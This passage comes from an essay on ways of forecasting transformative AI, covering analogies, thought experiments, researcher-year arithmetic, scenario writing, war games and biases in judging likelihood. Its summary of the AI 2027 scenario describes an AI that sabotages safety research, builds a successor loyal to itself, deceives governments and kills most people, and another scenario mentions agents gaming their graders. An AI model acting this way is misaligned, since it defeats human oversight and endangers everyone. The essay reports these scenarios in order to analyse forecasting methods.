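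*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments to separate wording from content, found that describing AI in human terms had almost no effect on readers' views. The researchers edited published articles into two versions. One described AI in human terms, for example by saying that nobody understands how models "think", and the other gave the same information without such terms. Participants answered questions on topics such as losing control of AI and losing jobs to it, both before and after reading seven or eight pages. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views shifted substantially.

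Hou and colleagues gave their main groups the same facts in different words, while Bingaman's and Chen's studies gave participants different messages about what AI is or does. This may explain why the results differ, and it suggests that people who want to change minds about AI should worry less about single words than about the overall message. But each experiment measured opinions soon after one exposure, and years of exposure could have a larger effect.

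The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote about AI metaphors in *Science* in 2024, is concerned about the effect of years of exposure to them. According to Selwyn's *AI … Minding Our Language*, she thinks many of the field's basic terms, such as "neural network" and "machine learning", encourage people to treat AI as a mind. People may then find it natural to replace a human counsellor with a chatbot, or to assume that an AI's score on an IQ test means what a person's would. IGC Publishing's *the language of ai* (2025) praises her essay for showing how deeply embedded such assumptions have become.

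Metaphors that make AI seem less like a mind can also mislead people. *Jagged Intelligence*, a later essay by Mitchell in The Yale Review, lists gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad among the achievements of AI systems. Someone who thinks of a language model as a parrot should be surprised by those medals. If they aren't, they probably weren't using the parrot metaphor to make predictions.

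*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from more than 12,000 Americans and studied how these related to trust. A survey like this can't show that the metaphor came first, because someone who calls AI a thief may have chosen that word because they already distrusted AI.

### One analogy only, or one chosen afterwards

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, thinks most analogies about AI risk do more harm than good. He cites Ajeya Cotra's comparison of training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever, which would work just as well for anyone who wants to reassure people. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a friendly-looking animal *can* turn dangerous, not that AI is likely to.

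Barnett sees the same selectiveness in comparisons with evolution. Evolution shaped humans to have children, yet humans invented contraception, so some people expect AI to abandon the goals its developers gave it. Barnett suggests comparing training with how a person learns in a single lifetime, which points to a less alarming conclusion. He accepts analogies for explaining an idea, but he thinks anyone who uses one as evidence should look for every relevant case, including those that don't support their view, and work out how often the feared result occurred.

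Readers objected that Barnett's preferred method, a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, also relies on informal comparisons. He has to decide which trends to extend, and there is no detailed theory of future AI to replace analogies with. One reader proposed a compromise: offer a second plausible analogy and explain why the first is better. This seems right, because people can then see where the two differ. Despite its title, the 2023 blog post *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* accepts metaphors as aids to intuition. It cautions against claims that AI will certainly cause something because it is just like something else.

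Relying on a single analogy is a bad sign, since any new technology resembles many older ones. Choosing an analogy after reaching the conclusion is worse, and harder to notice, especially in yourself. You can check by changing the facts of the familiar case. If you expect AI to spread slowly because factories took forty years to benefit from electricity, you can ask whether you would bring your forecast forward if you learned that they had really taken five. If you wouldn't, the forecast came from somewhere else, and it's worth finding out where. Similarly, someone who thinks the pandemic shows that AI will change everything by next year can ask whether the Ebola figures affect their forecast.

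### Thought experiments about size

An analogy with a past event can't easily convey a change larger than any in the past. Several writers have instead imagined altering one feature of the world and worked out what would follow.

In 2021 Karnofsky imagined a machine called the Duplicator, which instantly copies a person, including their memories and skills. Today it takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a scientist. With a Duplicator, a laboratory could copy its best scientist a thousand times in a morning. More copies would have more ideas, which would restart the feedback loop between population and ideas that ended when families became smaller. Karnofsky thought this would make the economy grow explosively, and that people who could run on computers would have an even larger effect.

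The Duplicator is useful because it doesn't require anyone to believe in superhuman intelligence. The copies are ordinary people, and the growth comes entirely from how easy they are to make. A doubter therefore has to say either that AI won't do what a human researcher does, or that copying such a researcher would change less than Karnofsky thinks.

Robin Hanson went into much more detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumed that engineers learn to scan human brains and run the scans as software minds, which he calls ems, and he used standard economics to work out how ems would live. Because ems are cheap to copy, competition drives their wages down to about the cost of the computers they run on. Most ems are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a person, so it experiences roughly 83 years in a calendar month. The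 age itself might last only a year or two in human time.

AI developers have not scanned brains, so the brain emulations ("ems") that Hanson starts from now look unlikely to come first. But his argument about wages doesn't depend on them. If people can copy any kind of worker cheaply and in large numbers, the price of that work should fall towards the cost of running a copy. His portrait of em society applies less well to AI systems, because ems want what humans want and AI systems might not.

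Dario Amodei's phrase for the same idea is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a 2024 essay he described millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on a task for days or weeks at a time, and thinks 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The phrase helps readers picture a data centre as a source of science. But unlike a country's citizens, the AIs would mostly have to rely on others to run farms, drive lorries and build laboratories.

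In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the scientific and technological progress of the century after 1925 had arrived in ten years. This thought experiment doesn't require picturing the AI at all. On that timetable, the atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima in early 1927, and the contraceptive pill goes on sale in 1928. Herbert Hoover, who became president in March 1929, has to deal with the Moon landing, the personal computer and the World Wide Web within a single term. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts about 31 hours instead of 13 days.

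The exercise shows why institutions might struggle even if every invention were welcome, because elections and court cases would still take as long as they do now. It doesn't show that such a decade is possible. A reader who finds it hard to imagine should also ask whether the difficulty comes from the inventions themselves or from how quickly they would all have to be built and tested.

### From copies to researcher-years

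Simple arithmetic can turn a country of geniuses into a number. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of an AI that can do everything a good researcher does at a desk. Each works ten times as fast as a person and never stops, so it works 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee. Each year the copies do

100,000 × 10 × (8,760 ÷ 2,000) = 4.38 million researcher-years of work

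UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers in the world in 2018, so one company would have added roughly half as many. The number of copies, their speed and their ability are all invented. People who use this kind of arithmetic often stop here, but the result is only the amount of work the copies could do if nothing held them up.

According to Anthropic's study of its own workforce, the company's AI agents first worked more hours than its staff in March 2026, and five months later they worked six times as many (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). With about 3,500 employees on a 40-hour week, that comes to 840,000 agent hours a week, as many as 21,000 people would work. In the company's research organisation, agents worked 19 hours for every staff hour, according to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR.

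Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that the total covers sessions directed by employees and leaves out any wait longer than 30 minutes. Shorter waits may count as work. Since 80% of session time is spent waiting, agents could be doing anywhere between 1.2 and 6 hours of work for every human hour. An agent hour is also not worth a fixed number of human hours, since an agent may write a program in a minute or spend an afternoon on a mistake.

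Wilmers and colleagues concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports their estimates that reading everything an employee's agents write in a week would take 12 hours in marketing and 424 hours in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours. At the reading speed they assumed, 424 hours is about 6.4 million words, or roughly eleven copies of *War and Peace*.

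Nobody reads all of that, and the work doesn't seem to have suffered much so far. Engineers were submitting about five times as many changes to the company's code as they had in December 2025. According to PyTorchKR, the researchers compared agents' code with human code that the same person had submitted in the same month, and found no difference in how often colleagues later deleted or reversed it. But engineers decide which tasks to give to agents, and more code doesn't necessarily make a better product. The share of sessions that employees spend managing agents also rose from 10% to 22%, and some employees have built agents to sort through other agents' requests.

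If the imagined researchers also had to wait for people, they would lose most of their advantage. Suppose a copy running at human speed works for 12 minutes and then waits 48 minutes for a reply, which matches the 80%. At ten times the speed, it finishes the same work in 1.2 minutes but still waits 48 minutes for the reply. The cycle falls from 60 minutes to about 49, so the copy gets the work done only 1.2 times as fast. Suppose also that half of the finished work is wrong or repeats what another copy has done.

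| Assumption added at each step | Researcher-years of work per year |
|---|---|
| 100,000 copies work the hours and speed of a person | 100,000 |
| They work ten times as fast | 1,000,000 |
| They run day and night | 4,380,000 |
| They stop to wait for people | 107,000 |
| Half of their work is wrong or repeated | 53,000 |

If each reply took a person five minutes, the company would need about 44,500 full-time staff to answer the copies day and night. It would then gain very little from using the copies instead of hiring researchers.

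If each copy could do ten times as much work before stopping to ask for help, the total would rise from 53,000 researcher-years to 438,000, and the company would need fewer people to answer questions. Once AI is fast, making it faster matters much less than making it able to work alone for longer. How often agents stop for help is therefore a better sign of a transformation than how many are running.

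Even copies that never needed help would have to wait for experiments. If a ten-year medical project consists of four years of reading, planning and analysis and six years of laboratory work and trials, instant thinking cuts it to six years. Amodei allows for this. He expected millions of fast geniuses to make biology advance only about ten times as fast, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. But for this project to go ten times as fast, the six years of laboratory work and trials would have to shrink to one. Better simulations and more trials run side by side might save some of that time, but they couldn't shorten the five years it takes to learn whether patients are still healthy five years after treatment.

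## Writing scenarios and playing them out

Counting researcher-years shows how much work AI might do, but not who would notice first, how governments would react or what would happen the month after. Anyone who writes a scenario has to answer those questions, because the story must include what people do between "AI does most research" and "the world is transformed".

### From nuclear war to the price of oil

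Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked at RAND in the 1950s, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might begin, unfold and end. He called them "scenarios", a word he borrowed from film-making. He thought that officials who refused to picture such a war could neither prevent it nor limit the damage. Some critics replied that picturing a nuclear war so calmly made one more likely.

Pierre Wack and his colleagues brought the method to the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s most of Shell's managers expected oil to stay cheap and plentiful, and Wack's first scenarios did little to change their minds. So he wrote out the future they already believed in and listed what it required. For example, exporting countries would have to keep pumping as much oil as buyers wanted, even when they had no use for the extra money. Wack called these requirements miracles. In other scenarios, the exporters held back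 and the price jumped. The actual price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. The exercise's value to Shell is hard to judge because much of the evidence comes from people who worked on it.

Wack's trick also works for AI. Someone who expects 2045 to look much like today can write out that future year by year and count the miracles it requires.

### How *AI 2027* came about

The best-known scenario about advanced AI is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the small group behind it. His co-author Eli Lifland described how they worked in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. The group had noticed that many people talked about an AI takeover but hardly anyone had worked out how one would happen. Their procedure also suits smaller subjects, such as the future of a translation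 agency with 20 staff, owned by an invented character called Marta.

Marta needs a question with a date, so she asks what her agency could be selling at the end of 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues did something similar. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and they asked what that might look like.

Marta then describes the present. Software drafts most of her commercial work, people still translate the court documents, and three clients provide half her income. *AI 2027* similarly opens in mid-2025, within months of its publication, with AI agents that can order a burrito but bungle many tasks and attract few regular users. Starting from facts readers can check makes it harder for a writer to skip the years between now and the transformed world.

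After that she moves forward one period at a time, asking how each person or organisation would respond to what has just happened. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next one, and continued until they reached an ending, without choosing one in advance. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. In Marta's first period, the early months of 2027, her largest client might demand a third off the price. If she agrees, she can't give anyone a pay rise that autumn, and her two best court translators may leave. She probably wouldn't have found that problem by asking how AI will affect translation.

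At this step, a writer who always picks the most likely next event will produce a story that is too calm, as Lifland explained on the podcast. Suppose a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. It probably won't happen in any particular month, so the writer will always leave it out, yet there is a 67% chance that it happens at least once over three years. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* should probably have included more surprises, although each one would have given critics something to mock. Marta could list a few such events and roll dice to decide whether they happen.

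Numbers let other people check the story and help the writer catch contradictions. In *AI 2027*, the leading company, a fictional firm called OpenBrain, trains a model with 4 × 10^27 calculations, 200 times as many as GPT-4 needed, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. In early 2026 its AI speeds up research on better software by 50%, so the company makes 18 months of progress in a year. Marta has to give a price per page and a wage bill for the agency in her story, and may discover from them that it would go bankrupt in 2028.

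Scenario writers have to choose some details they can't predict. Lifland's team had no idea what goals a future AI would have, so they listed several possibilities and put the most likely one into the story. He recalls giving that one perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

A branch in a scenario shows which decision the outcome depends on. After finishing their first ending, in which humanity dies, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. Lifland said they also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They tried to write a version in which humanity had plenty of time to make AI safe, but couldn't find a believable way for governments to agree to it. They settled for a slowdown of a few months that happens to be long enough.

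They took criticism from over 100 people, including dozens of specialists, and played about 25 games based on the subject. The rewriting took more than a year. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of the year, and Romeo Dean worked out how much computing power the companies would have. Scott Alexander, the blogger who made fun of Neom, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland thinks this contributed a great deal to the scenario's success. If he's right, the scenario is convincing partly because it is well written.

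### What happens in it

In the scenario, AI systems improve through 2026, mostly at writing code. Early in 2027 they come close to automating it completely, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. The theft closes most of the gap between China and the United States, so both hurry. OpenBrain's systems now do AI research themselves, which is the feedback loop Good described, and within about a year they are much better than the best humans at every mental task.

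The AI has also developed goals of its own. Staff see signs that it is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and someone leaks a memo about this to *The New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

If the committee votes to keep racing, the AI designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor spreads through the company and the government, then builds robots that build more robots. The United States and China make a peace deal that hands power to a jointly designed AI, without knowing that the systems on both sides are working against them. In 2030, once the AI can manage without people, it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design, and the American AI turns out to be trustworthy. Lifland says the authors agreed that the people in this ending could not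 have been confident their approach would work.

### Why the title has the wrong year for most purposes

The modal date for an event is the single most likely one. The median date is when the event is as likely as not to have happened. They can be years apart, as they are for an invented forecaster with these beliefs about AGI:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
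|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 14% | 44% |
| 2029 | 10% | 54% |
| 2030 | 7% | 61% |
| Later or never | 39% | |

The forecaster's mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. A journalist who reported the mode one year and the median the next would announce a two-year delay, even though the forecast hadn't changed.

Something like this happened to *AI 2027*. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland complained that newspapers had compared the group's old mode with its newer medians, or with the output of a new model. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Some articles also implied that the group had once been confident about 2027. His post gives the medians for AGI:

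| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

There was also a real delay. Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later in the nine months after publication, and has since moved slightly earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026), gave median dates between November 2027 and January 2030 for an earlier milestone, AI so good at coding that the company that made it would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. Those dates assume that companies move as fast as the technology allows.

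The newspapers were careless, but the mistake is easy to make when a title has a year in it, and Lifland admits that the group did not display its medians very prominently. It added a note to the front page in November 2025. By the time of publication, no one in the group had 2027 as their median, but moving the story to 2028 would have required extensive rewriting because every event depended on the ones before it. Lifland's own median was 2038 when he began drafting the story, but people can learn from writing about a date without believing in it.

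### The argument over the timeline model

*AI 2027* came with five research appendices, which many readers took as a reason to trust its date. titotal (2025), a blogger and computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, examined the timelines appendix and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The appendix predicts when companies will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

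One version of the model extends METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, but requires success 80% of the time instead of half. It starts at 15 minutes and doubles after 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and the total for all of them, however many there are, is

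4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches infinity in under four years from any starting point, even if today's AI could only manage tasks that take a billionth of a second. titotal found hardly any justification for choosing such a strange curve over the many others that also accelerate.

The choice makes a large difference. Lifland required an AI to complete tasks that take a person ten years before he would count it as a superhuman coder. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. With a steady doubling time of 4.5 months, AI would need about 73 months to get there. With the shrinking doubling time, it would need about 37. (The model then shortens both, to allow for AI's help with the research.)

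The forecasters preferred a second version, which starts from the date when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that METR designed. The appendix includes a curve fitted to past scores, but titotal discovered that the code doesn't use it and instead uses the forecasters' own estimates of the date. Lifland said the curve had informed those estimates, but they differed from it considerably. A graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as the scenario's prediction didn't come from the model either.

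titotal's most general criticism is that METR's 11 data points are consistent with very different futures. Two accelerating curves fitted the points almost equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030, while the other predicted that AI would be completing tasks a few months long by then. titotal also drew six curves that someone might defend, without endorsing any of them. On these curves, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never.

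Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph was misleading and dropped one of their arguments for acceleration. But they maintained that forecasters have to include important influences even without data, and may reasonably use judgement to adjust a fitted curve. They called their model the least bad one available and challenged others to do better. A revised version, which Lifland had already prepared, moved the median dates for a superhuman coder to 2029 and 2030, but still gave a 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

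Others took positions in between. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the substance of the critique but thought it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises titotal's work but still defends using imperfect models. Its author had earlier experimented with the code and set the chance of the strange curve to roughly zero because it looked suspicious.

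titotal seems right about what kind of evidence the appendix provides. It mostly records the judgement of well-informed people in the form of a program. Someone who believed the date more because of the simulations should go back to trusting it exactly as much as they trust the forecasters, and being the least bad model doesn't make it a good one. The criticism does much less damage to the story. If AI took over coding in 2033 instead of 2027, a rival government would still want to steal it, and a company would still have to decide what to do about a worrying memo.

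### Other scenarios, and what they leave out

Kokotajlo had already published a year-by-year scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He put much less effort into it than into the later one. It included export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, both of which happened. He later said he had "chickened out" of continuing the story to AGI and beyond.

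In July 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, released a third scenario, *AI 2040*, also called "Plan A". It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration in AI research, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list and a positive vision. *AI 2040* describes the long, safe slowdown that the group couldn't make believable when writing *AI 2027*. It could do so partly because the group was now writing about what governments *should* do, and no longer had to show that they probably would.

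Even this slow scenario involves very fast change. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. A reader's comment on the announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That is 70% growth a year, or a doubling every 16 months, which is a little slower than the summary's figure. A dividend paid to every citizen also makes the average person about 200 times richer.

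In a comment on the announcement, one reader objected that the plan left out the politics. It seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can only manage together with China, a view few politicians held in 2026. It also doesn't consider that the government might take over the AI companies, although voters might like that and there are legal precedents. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the same forum, another reader wondered who such documents are for, since much of this one would seem too strange to a politician.

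*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. In one scenario, "Plateau", progress stalls in late 2026 as AI companies run out of good training data, agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose interest. In "A bright winter", a hopeful ending to this scenario, a company called FrontierAI finishes a huge training run in 2027 with only modest gains, and AI shares crash. But small, cheap models spread to phones and laptops, doctors learn to check AI diagnoses, and by 2029 most people regard AI as just another tool. Progress has not actually stalled in late 2026, but a reader could move the stall to a later year and keep most of the plot.

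| Scenario | What it makes concrete | What it mostly leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Yearly steps in AI technology and spending | Everything after 2026, including AGI |
| *AI 2027* | Monthly progress inside one company, espionage, a decisive vote | Daily life, and countries other than the United States and China |
| *AI 2040* | A treaty, its effects on growth and work, a way to share the gains | Why politicians would agree to it |
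| "Plateau", with "A bright winter" | Technical reasons for a stall, and how people use modest AI | Figures for jobs, wages and growth |

Scenarios tend to have gaps where their writers know least. Kokotajlo's group knows AI companies well, and its stories describe events inside them in the most detail. "A bright winter" states in a single sentence that slower change gives most people time to adapt, without explaining how someone like Marta would do so.

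The think tank Centre for Future Generations also built scenarios by combining answers to a set of questions, rather than following one story forward. It listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and cut them to nine that were reasonably independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether a binding international safety agreement exists. Nine such questions have 2^9 = 512 possible sets of answers. The team struck out combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it judged that the United States and China wouldn't start an all-out AI race unless AI could speed up its own development. Ruling out that one pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations. The team grouped the rest into about ten types of future, which it revised over several months with outside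 experts.

This makes it harder to overlook a whole kind of future, which is easy to do when writing one story forward. But the resulting set isn't a fair sample of what might happen. The team left out futures in which powerful AI is free to download and nobody misuses it on a large scale, because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers, not because it thought these futures unlikely. Because of this choice, the ten endings aren't evidence that freely available AI usually leads to disaster.

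### When one picture crowds out the others

A vivid scenario can take over a person's thinking even when they don't believe it is likely. Wulfsohn (2018) describes how this happened to him in *The tyranny of the god scenario*. In his "god scenario", a superintelligent machine arrives suddenly, has complete power over humanity, and either saves or destroys it. If asked, he would have given this a probability well below 50%, but it was the future he thought about. He "paid lip service" to the alternatives, such as slow progress or machines that people could control directly, and didn't want them to be true. When he watched a funny video of a dog barking at its own reflection, he thought of how helpless humans might be beside a far greater intelligence.

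Wulfsohn had the opposite problem from Carlsmith, whose stated belief in the danger was stronger than his gut belief. Wulfsohn felt the god scenario more strongly than he believed it. He could set the feeling aside when he made a deliberate estimate, but the rest of the time it influenced him, for example in which topics he had ideas about and what he felt like working on.

He attributes the attraction partly to a taste for science fiction, a very well-written blog post, and the high value he places on intelligence. It loosened gradually. In his research, he treated AI safety as something that benefits every country and had to work out other scenarios in detail, which made them feel more real. Talking to Katja Grace and Robin Hanson also helped, as did a report in *The Economist*, even though he disagreed with most of its arguments. He admits that he also began to want the other scenarios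 to be likely because he could contribute more in them.

Wulfsohn's account is one person's description of his own mind from memory, but the remedy takes little effort. Anyone who has pictured one future in detail should picture another with the same care, and the second should differ in the respect that matters, such as the speed of change. The two endings of *AI 2027* finish differently, but superintelligence arrives at about the same time in both, so someone who reads only those has just one picture of how fast change might happen. Reading "Plateau" as well would fill that gap. A reader who finds "A bright winter" natural and can't picture anything else has the same problem and should read *AI 2027*.

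### Playing it with other people

A lone writer decides what everyone in the story wants. In a role-playing game, other people make those decisions, and they often do things the writer would not have thought of.

The game Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a loosely structured exercise and gained firmer rules a year later. Players usually form four teams, each trying to develop radically transformative AI. The teams might represent the governments of the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of the game's creators, said attempts to make it much shorter had failed. It can also be played online, but the designers find games in person more instructive.

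The people who ran the game published their lessons after 43 sessions over about four years. They found that races between teams made the world less stable, avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation, companies' interests clashed with those of their governments, and AI's abilities could change very quickly. These lessons describe what players did under a particular set of rules. If the rules reward the team that gets powerful AI first, players will race, and if the rules let technology advance quickly, it will. The lessons about how people behave are more informative than the one about how fast AI changes, since the designers didn't script the players' decisions. Even so, players have much less to lose than the leaders they play, so they may decide differently.

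The AI Futures Project ran about 25 sessions of its own tabletop exercise to prepare *AI 2027*. Players act as governments, companies and AI systems, and tell one another what they do in each period. After one game, a participant thought China had been less bold than it could have been, and wanted to play again with China pushing early for a deal. Replaying the game helps show what an ending depended on. It depended on the person playing China if it changes when someone else takes that role, whereas the starting position or the rules probably caused it if five different groups all reach it.

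RAND runs games on a larger scale, with hundreds of simulations according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. In the format described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants face a sudden crisis for American security or the economy that is also a sign that transformative AI is coming. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads them through what it means and what to do. The games leave out the years before the crisis, so they train people to react but give little evidence of how likely such a crisis is.

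The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, asked for hopeful scenarios instead. Its 2022 worldbuilding contest offered prizes of up to $100,000 for descriptions of the world in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AGI. The rules excluded dystopias. Entrants had to supply a timeline from the present, short stories about a day in someone's life, and answers to questions about how their world worked. The timeline was the hardest part to write convincingly, because it is easier to describe a pleasant 2045 than to explain how the world got there. Because entries had to describe a good outcome, they aren't evidence of how likely one is.

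Players often say that such games changed how they think, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of their beliefs before and after, though it wouldn't be difficult. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an anonymous survey of the audience at a Harvard event that didn't involve a game. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers the organisers could match, the average estimate of the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Before the event, 93% already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, so they may have been easy to persuade. The survey also had no comparison group.

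A game can change players' beliefs without making them more accurate. A game about a race would probably make players expect one, whether or not a real race is coming. A better study would randomly assign volunteers to play or not play, then ask both groups to forecast events over the next year, such as whether two named governments will sign an agreement on AI. More accurate forecasts from the players would show that the game taught them something about the world, while greater worry alone would show only that they had absorbed the designers' opinion.

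Marta can run a small version in an afternoon. She asks one of her court translators to play the translators, a friend who buys translations to play the largest client, and her accountant to play a rival agency. She announces what AI can do in early 2027, and each player decides how to respond before she moves on six months. In her written scenario, the client asked for a third off the price, but the friend playing the client may instead cancel the contract and hire one of Marta's translators to check the machine's work.

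## Giving a vivid scenario a probability

A scenario that helps someone take a possibility seriously can also make them overestimate how likely it is. By the end of the afternoon, Marta may feel sure that her largest client will cancel. She has watched a friend cancel in the game, heard the reasons and started planning around it. The friend buys translations, so the decision is some evidence of what a real client might do, but it was one choice by one person in a game.

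### Why added detail lowers the probability

According to the conjunction rule, several things happening together cannot be more probable than any one of them. Every future in which China steals an American AI model and AI then takes over AI research is also a future in which AI takes over AI research. Adding a detail to a story therefore lowers its probability, unless the detail is certain given the rest of the story. But people often find the more detailed story easier to believe.

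Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, an outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85%, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the first option became "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of another group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

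They found the same error in forecasts. In 1982 they asked some people for the probability that an event would happen in 1983, and asked others for the probability that the same event would happen along with a possible cause.

| Event | Probability given to the event alone | Cause added | Probability given to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
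| The United States and the Soviet Union break off diplomatic relations | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

The flood estimates came from 245 students. The diplomatic ones came from 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Tversky and Kahneman think people find it natural to ask how likely the break would be *if* Russia invaded Poland. That probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate of the chance that both happen.

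Some psychologists have defended the students who got the Linda question wrong. In ordinary conversation, someone offered a choice between "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" might reasonably take the first to mean a teller who isn't a feminist. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that this can't explain the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one version of the question. He suggests counting the details your favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

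The effect doesn't appear every time. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated a later version of the experiment with 1,032 Americans. Some participants guessed that about 10 in 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, and others guessed that about 19 in 100 were both bank tellers and feminists. But for James, a rebellious man from a bohemian family, the guesses were 18 in 100 for Republicans and 15 in 100 for Republicans who were also artists, so the error disappeared. Tversky and Kahneman said that they built their problems to produce errors, and that the results don't show how common such errors are.

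Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that people made fewer of these errors when they received small payments for correct answers, and far fewer when they could consult one another. Asking for counts instead of percentages also reduces the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. 65% gave the second group a higher figure than the first. When other students answered for a sample of 100 men, 25% made the error, and this fell to 11% when they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Someone judging a scenario can likewise ask in how many of 100 possible futures each part of the story happens.

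### What imagining an event does to belief

Imagining an event can make it seem likelier, even without added details. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, before the 1976 presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Asking some students to explain the event as well made no difference.

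Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter showed in 1982 that imagining could also change what people do. Some homeowners heard about the benefits of cable television, while others imagined enjoying those benefits themselves. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about them.

Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to imagine. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, a reprint of a 1985 paper), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Some students were given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others were given obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than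 students who only read about them. With the obscure symptoms, imagining made the disease seem less likely.

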